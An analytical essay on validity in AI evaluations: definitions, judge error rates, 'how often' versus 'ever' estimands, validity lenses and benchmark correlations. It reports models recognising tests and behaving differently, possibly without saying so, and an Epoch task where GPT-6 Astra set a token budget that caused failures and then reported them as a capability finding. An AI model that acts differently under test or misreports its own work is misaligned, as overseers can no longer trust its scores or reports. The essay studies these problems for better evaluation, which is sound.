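A researcher can look for evidence of the same concept in different areas, depending on the context. Scholars had called the United States a "welfare laggard" because it lacked the standard European programmes until the New Deal. The sociologist Theda Skocpol replied that they had overlooked other forms of provision, such as veterans' benefits and support for mothers and children.

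A researcher can also use different indicators for different countries. In a five-country study of political participation, Nie, Powell and Prewitt used party membership as an indicator in four of the countries. Party membership has a different form and meaning in the United States, so they used participation in election campaigns there.

The remaining remedy is to keep one indicator and adjust its scores. Moene and Wallerstein wanted to measure public spending on people outside the labour force. American public health spending went largely to such people, while other countries paid for health care regardless of employment. Moene and Wallerstein therefore multiplied the other countries' health spending figures by a coefficient that reduced them.

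All three have counterparts in AI evaluation. An evaluator might examine a chatbot's replies, or the emails that an agent writes and sends. The list of patterns might vary by language or country, since a word that is an insult in one place may be harmless in another. An evaluator could also divide the number of demeaning patterns by the number of words, much as economists express national income per person, so that systems do not score worse merely because their outputs are longer.

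These remedies do not make typical and adversarial use interchangeable. Adcock and Collier's examples involve measuring the same concept in different places, but the rates for typical and adversarial use measure different things, so no coefficient can convert one into the other. Adjustment also has drawbacks. Many scholars of democracy deliberately apply the same minimal definition everywhere, because they think formal procedures matter even where their meaning varies. An AI evaluator might reasonably use one list of insults for every country too, but would have to acknowledge that the list fits some countries better than others.

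### When a model recognises the test

Testing is itself a context that some AI models can recognise, an ability developers call evaluation awareness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the two models in November. One was that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already acknowledged in GPT-6 Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show about behaviour in other situations.

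If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, evaluators who want to measure its behaviour in ordinary use but collect outputs from recognised tests have sampled from the wrong population. A larger sample won't help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested. Even if the instrument works perfectly and every annotator applies the guidelines correctly, the score will understate the model's bad behaviour in ordinary use.

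A model that recognises a test might still behave as it otherwise would, but evaluators cannot assume so, and they may not be able to tell when a model has recognised one. One visible sign is written reasoning about how the model will be graded. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra also recognised tests without writing this down, in which case counting such remarks would understate how often it happens. For demeaning text, outputs from actual use are better evidence than test outputs, although evaluators can collect them only after people have started using the system.

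### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with the right outputs, a score depends on the judge, whether that is a person, a classifier or another language model. To see how errors affect it, take the yes-or-no question of whether an output demeans anyone. Let a be the true rate, meaning the share of outputs in the population that are demeaning under the definition. This is the estimand, the true quantity that the score estimates. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of demeaning outputs that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of other outputs that it flags by mistake. The expected score is

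TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The left-hand term counts the correct flags and the right-hand term counts the false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can receive different scores from the same judge, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose half of each system's outputs are demeaning. On system A's outputs the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, and on system B's it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16. For every 1,000 outputs, we would expect these results:

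| Outputs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning | 500 | 500 |
| Demeaning and flagged | 450 | 380 |
| Not demeaning but flagged | 150 | 80 |
| All flagged | 600 | 460 |
| Judged correctly | 800 | 800 |

Systems A and B both have a true rate of 0.50, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.46. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed cases equally, but false alarms raise the score while missed cases lower it. The judge makes 150 false alarms and misses 50 cases on system A, and makes 80 false alarms and misses 120 cases on system B.

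False alarms matter even more when the behaviour is rare. If only 1% of system B's outputs were demeaning and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the expected score would be 0.76 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.99, or about 0.17. Nearly all the flagged outputs would be false alarms.

Evaluators who know the two error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B. The error rates are difficult to find because someone has to carefully label a sample of each system's outputs under the definition and compare those labels with the judge's. Without a clear definition, there is no standard for checking the judge's labels, so a claim that a judge is "90% accurate" has no definite meaning.

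Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judges' error rates differ between systems, including when the judge is a language model. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges, one of them based on GPT-4, often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for harmful behaviour. They rarely saw this error with other models. Wataoka and colleagues found that language model judges tend to favour their own outputs. Mazeika and colleagues found that measured success rates changed with output length, which Chouldechova and colleagues think may be due to judge error.

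A language model can apply the guidelines to far more outputs than human annotators could read, but judging more outputs does not reduce these biases. Evaluators who check such a judge against human labels often pool the results across systems. In the example above, a pooled check would have shown 80% accuracy and no sign of a problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system. Human annotators need the same check, since they too may find one system's style harder to read than another's.

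### "How often" and "ever"

Two evaluators can use the same definition, outputs and judge and still report different quantities, because they combine the results differently. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of producing demeaning text each time it answers a certain prompt, and that the answers are independent. Someone who asks how often this happens will get 1%. Someone who asks whether it ever happens in 392 answers will find that the probability is

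1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

How often a model produces a certain kind of output and whether it ever does are different estimands, and the second also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the output, the probability of seeing it at least once is about 10% in 10 attempts and about 63% in 100. A score for whether the output ever appears therefore means little unless the evaluators report how many outputs they collected for each prompt.

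Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method of eliciting harmful answers and 0.31 for an existing one. For their own method, Huang and colleagues generated 392 answers to each request, used a model to pick the most promising and counted a success if the judge flagged it. For the existing method, they judged a single answer. Their method might still be better, but comparing these two rates doesn't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for patients on a new treatment and three-year survival for everyone else.

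An average can also hide how a behaviour is distributed across prompts. One system might demean someone every time it answers 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 1% chance of doing so on every prompt. Both produce demeaning text in 1% of answers. But if evaluators collect 392 answers to each prompt, the first system will produce demeaning text at least once on 1% of prompts and the second on about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an experiment with 100 requests. As they changed a model's settings, the success rate for single answers mostly stayed near 20%, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose.

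The choice of estimand depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company that wants to know what its users typically see should ask how often a behavior occurs. A regulator worried about a patient attacker has reason to ask whether it ever occurs within the number of attempts such an attacker could plausibly make. The definition of demeaning text in Wallach and colleagues' example instead adds up occurrences. Fifty insults in one output and one insult in each of fifty outputs both give a total of 50, although many more users would probably encounter an insult in the second case.

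Readers often cannot tell which estimand a published score refers to. Chouldechova and colleagues found that red-teaming researchers frequently define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Unless the researchers kept detailed records, nobody can later recalculate the scores on a common basis.

Judge errors distort "ever" scores the most. If a system never produces demeaning text and a judge wrongly flags 1% of its outputs, the "how often" score will be about 1%, close to the true rate of zero. But if the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 392 outputs is again about 98%, so the system will appear to fail on almost every prompt. An evaluator who reports an "ever" score therefore needs people to check the flagged outputs before counting any as failures.

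## Testing whether the scores mean what is claimed

Even with a careful definition, a suitable sample and an accurate judge, a score may not support the claim people make with it. Wallach and colleagues describe seven "lenses" for checking whether it does, each supplying a different kind of evidence. They want evaluators to apply these lenses before anyone uses the scores, and to check again whenever someone uses a measure in a new setting.

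### Seven lenses

| Lens | What evaluators check | Example for demeaning text | Nearest type in Adcock and Collier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the definition, instrument and scores look reasonable | A colleague notices that the patterns omit common slurs | None |
| Content | Whether the definition covers the main aspects of the concept, and whether the instrument matches the definition | People with disabilities point out that the patterns omit calling them "inspirational" | Content validation, for the instrument only |
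| Convergent | Whether the scores agree with other measures of the same or a similar concept | Compare human counts with those of a classifier that looks for the same patterns | Convergent validation |
| Discriminant | Whether the scores differ from measures of other concepts | Compare the counts with scores for hostile text | Discriminant validation |
| Hypothesis | Whether the scores support something already known about the concept | Test whether demeaning text is a common source of user complaints | Nomological validation |
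| Predictive | Whether the scores predict something related that lies outside the definition | Use an output's score to predict whether the prompt mentioned one of the groups | No exact match |
| Consequential | What happens because of the measurement | Find out whether a filter that uses the scores blocks people from writing about their own lives | None |

Psychologists' official standards listed predictive validity separately in 1954, then in 1966 merged it into criterion validity, which compares scores with a more direct measure of the same thing. Adcock and Collier treat that comparison as a special case of convergent validation. For the predictive lens in the AI version, the thing predicted only has to be related to the concept, which brings the check closer to nomological validation.

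The face and consequential lenses are additions to Adcock and Collier's framework. Adcock and Collier declined to use the label "face validity" because they found so many definitions of it, and "consequential" appears in their article only as one of the 37 adjectives. Wallach and colleagues admit face validity is subjective and needs support from other evidence. It is still worth checking because a colleague can spot a missing slur in minutes.

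A measure can pass some of these checks while measuring the wrong thing. A classifier that counts every mention of women as demeaning would do very well on the predictive check in the table, because outputs that mention women often follow prompts that mention them. Evaluators would discover the fault only by looking at outputs that mention women harmlessly. A measure that mostly tracks negative language might agree fairly well with human counts but miss "inspirational", which is demeaning but sounds like praise.

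In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of AI-based measurement in economics, Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain why several checks are better than one. Each check rules out some of the measures a researcher might have used, but none proves that a remaining measure is right.

Failed checks are also hard to interpret. If the counts of demeaning text are unrelated to complaints, the definition may be poor, the instrument may be faulty, or users may not bother to complain. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the test with another instrument that uses the same definition. If that instrument gives the expected result, the original is probably faulty. If both fail, the evaluators still don't know whether the definition or the hypothesis is wrong. Dell and Rambachan warn that when the theory is weak, a failure may be evidence against the theory.

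### The hibiscus definition

Wallach and colleagues apply the lenses to the systematized concept itself, which Adcock and Collier leave outside their tests. An example from Chouldechova and colleagues helps compare these positions. It defines a system's behavior as undesirable whenever its response contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise, and a simple text search would apply it without error. But a system that helped people build weapons could get a perfect score, and one that gave good gardening advice might score badly.

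On Adcock and Collier's account, these scores validly measure the systematized concept. Adcock and Collier can still reject the definition, because no one who studies AI safety uses the term to mean "hibiscus". The definition fails during conceptualization, before anyone assesses validity.

This position clarifies what needs fixing. The text search works, so improving it would waste time. Under this position, critics also cannot call a measure invalid merely because they prefer another definition. The drawback is that a company could truthfully announce that it had validated its hibiscus scores.

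If evaluators apply the lenses to the definition too, the hibiscus measure fails at once because it looks absurd and leaves out everything people mean by unsafe behaviour. Applying the lenses this way suits a field in which, as Wallach and colleagues argue, researchers seldom examine definitions closely. It also gives people outside the field a recognised way to object to a definition, whereas Adcock and Collier offer only general advice about justifying one.

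But hibiscus is an easy case, because every plausible meaning of "safety" rules it out. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a harder one. Most studies of jailbreaking, the practice of getting a system to ignore its safeguards, treat safety as refusing harmful requests, a definition that other researchers increasingly question. Someone worried about misuse may accept this definition, while someone worried about people in distress may object that a refusal can itself do harm. If validity includes the choice of definition, these two people may disagree about whether the same scores are valid even though they agree on every fact about the instrument. Adcock and Collier wanted to avoid this kind of endless argument.

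Chouldechova and colleagues, who include Wallach, stay close to the 2001 position. They judge measurement validity against the systematized concept and call a bad definition a "conceptual gap", which they distinguish from measurement error. But they also say that accurate measurements of a badly defined concept don't justify broad claims about safety. It seems best for evaluators to report separately whether the scores match the definition and whether the definition suits the purpose, and to require both for a claim about safety. Wallach and colleagues' distinction between conceptual and operational debates allows for this, as long as nobody merges the two findings into a single verdict of "valid".

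### Do consequences belong to validity?

The consequential lens broadens the idea of validity the most. Wallach and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued in 1987 that the consequences of a measurement should be fundamental to its validity. Their examples include annotator burnout, low pay for reading distressing text, and social groups feeling excluded because they weren't consulted about the definition.

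The main objection is that how people use a score cannot change what it measures. An accurate count of demeaning text remains accurate even if a company uses it to censor its users. If use affected validity, the same count could be invalid at that company and valid at another that used it more responsibly.

The objection is right about some consequences but not all. Suppose a filter that relies on the scores blocks a disabled user who is describing insults other people have directed at her. If the definition excludes quoted insults but the instrument counted them, the harm reveals a measurement error. If the definition includes them, the harm is a reason to reconsider the definition. But if the scores and the definition are both sound and the company has chosen a harsh policy, the policy is at fault. Low pay for annotators is likewise wrong whether or not their counts are correct, though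 exhausted annotators may also make more mistakes.

Evaluators should look into all of these consequences, but calling every bad one a validity failure would make it harder to tell whether to repair the instrument, change the definition or stop using the scores.

### Why agreement with labels is not enough

Many machine-learning researchers already compare their instruments with human-labelled data, and some have asked Wallach and colleagues why that isn't enough. Wallach and colleagues reply that it tests only one narrow kind of validity. If the annotators and the classifier both follow guidelines that omit "inspirational", they can agree perfectly and both miss it.

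The objection is stronger once everyone has accepted the definition. Dell and Rambachan separate the question of whether a definition captures the concept from the question of whether a procedure applies the definition correctly. Labels can answer the second question well. Researchers can even use a carefully labelled random sample to correct for an AI model's biased labels, because they can see from the sample how the model errs. But they cannot use the sample to check whether the definition captures the concept, because its labels follow the same definition.

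Raw agreement can also make a poor procedure look accurate. If 1% of outputs are demeaning, a classifier that never flags anything will agree with perfect human labels 99% of the time. Statistics that correct for chance agreement would score this classifier at zero.

Social scientists make the same mistakes when they use language models as instruments. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025. They found 27 in which researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept. These papers included 50 measurement tasks. The model labelled or coded data in 47 of them and simulated survey participants in the other three.

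For 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One prompt asked whether a post was "offensive" and left the meaning to the model. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed definitions that said what to include and exclude. Desai and colleagues coded what was in the prompts, and some researchers may have defined their concepts more fully elsewhere.

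The researchers reported no validation for eight tasks. Of the other 42 tasks, 28 had only one kind of evidence, and 39 had convergent evidence, usually a comparison with human labels. Some of these comparisons were weak. For eight tasks, researchers compared the model with an off-the-shelf tool, and for six of those they had not checked that the tool worked for the task. One comparison used 50 posts out of 68,000. If 1% of posts belonged to the category of interest, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

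These results weaken the argument that AI researchers should learn from how social scientists measure, because leading journals publish studies with the same shortcuts. Dell and Rambachan add that economists have historically paid less attention to construct validity (whether a measure captures the intended concept) than psychologists and survey designers, because economists could observe many of their variables, such as prices, directly. AI researchers can still borrow the framework, but publication in a respected social science journal is poor evidence that a measure is valid. Desai and Jacobs, two of the three researchers behind the journal study, also co-wrote the position paper, so they are criticising a literature they had recommended as a model.

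Halterman and Keith found that adding detailed definitions to prompts can make a language model's labels worse. Desai and colleagues reply that a definition does not always have to be in the prompt, because researchers need it mainly to check whether the model's labels match what they meant. A human team might share an understanding of "offensive" from its training and meetings, but nobody can trace a language model's interpretation of the word to a particular school of thought or group of people.

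### When benchmarks agree because of model size

Evaluators can also compare benchmarks with one another, for example by checking whether models that do well on one mathematics benchmark usually do well on others. This pattern would not be enough to show that the benchmarks all measure mathematical ability. Adcock and Collier warned that two indicators may correlate because both track something else, and for language models an obvious candidate is model size.

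Suppose two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.9 with model size and nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other will be

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

This looks like strong convergent evidence, although it comes entirely from size. If the observed correlation is 0.85, we can estimate what remains after accounting for size:

(0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.21.

So among models of the same size, a high score on one benchmark would say little about the score on the other.

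*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tried to address this problem by combining two existing methods. Psychologists use latent factor models, which explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities plus measurement error. When researchers apply these to language models without including model size, the main "ability" they find is largely a stand-in for size. Computer scientists use observational scaling laws, which compress benchmark scores into a few numbers and use those to predict performance on other tasks. This method leaves out measurement error, so it treats quirks of particular benchmarks as capabilities.

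In Kearns's "structured capabilities model", size influences capabilities, and capabilities produce benchmark scores with some error:

size → capabilities → scores + error.

Kearns fitted all three models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. The new model did better than the latent factor model on measures of fit that reward simplicity, and it did not produce the dominant factor that stood in for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law model.

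Larger models are often more capable, so an evaluator who simply subtracted the effect of size would remove real differences in ability along with the false agreement. Kearns avoids this by treating size as a cause of capability. But the method requires knowing each model's size, which developers of leading commercial models often keep secret.

Kearns is too optimistic in suggesting that many flawed benchmarks can give a good estimate "simply by the law of large numbers". That works only if the benchmarks' errors are largely independent. If developers have trained a model on the questions from a dozen mathematics benchmarks, averaging the twelve scores will not remove the advantage. Researchers also can't define a capability with a statistical model alone. It may show that certain tasks vary together, but someone still has to argue that what the tasks share should be called "reasoning".

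Benchmarks that use the same name for what they measure can also disagree. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, studied tests of coreference, which is when expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". Popular benchmarks define coreference differently and rank models differently. A failure to converge is therefore ambiguous too, since the benchmarks may be measuring one concept inaccurately or several concepts accurately.

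### Benchmark leaders at real work

The research group Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with how well AI models do the group's own work. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Staff gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, then graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees.

In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives their index scores as 164 and 166, respectively. These close scores do not show that GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics and behind in software engineering.

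In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had since set a record of 174 on the index. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index.

Leading the index therefore did not mean that a model could do Epoch's work unaided. This is evidence against reading the index as a measure of readiness for such work, but weaker evidence against reading it as a summary of benchmark performance, because the index and the work tasks measure different things. Hong and colleagues note that benchmark makers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. Their own tasks require models to gather context, use tools and exercise judgement.

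The hand-graded scores also have limits. The October comparison used only 11 tasks, all from one organisation whose staff did the grading. If all 11 counted equally, a model that fully succeeded at a single task instead of fully failing it would average about nine points higher. Another employer, with other tasks, might rank the models differently.

Hong and colleagues explain that the October average of 65% means the work met 65% of the items on the grading rubric, and that every such piece of work would still need revision or rejection. It does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job, since the models may have met mainly the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, when its own test setup had caused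 them.

### Who checks the evidence?

Desai and colleagues want journals to require researchers to disclose their definitions, the parts of their instruments and their evidence of validity, much as journals already expect survey researchers to report their questions and sampling. They also want the guidelines to call for more than one kind of validity evidence.

Outside reviewers provide some scrutiny of AI benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's latest reviews had graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", with no verdict on four others because Epoch lacked enough information. Because these are voluntary assessments by a research group, they do not oblige benchmark makers to publish a definition or defend it. A maker may even benefit from disclosing too little for a verdict, since it then avoids a "Flawed" grade.
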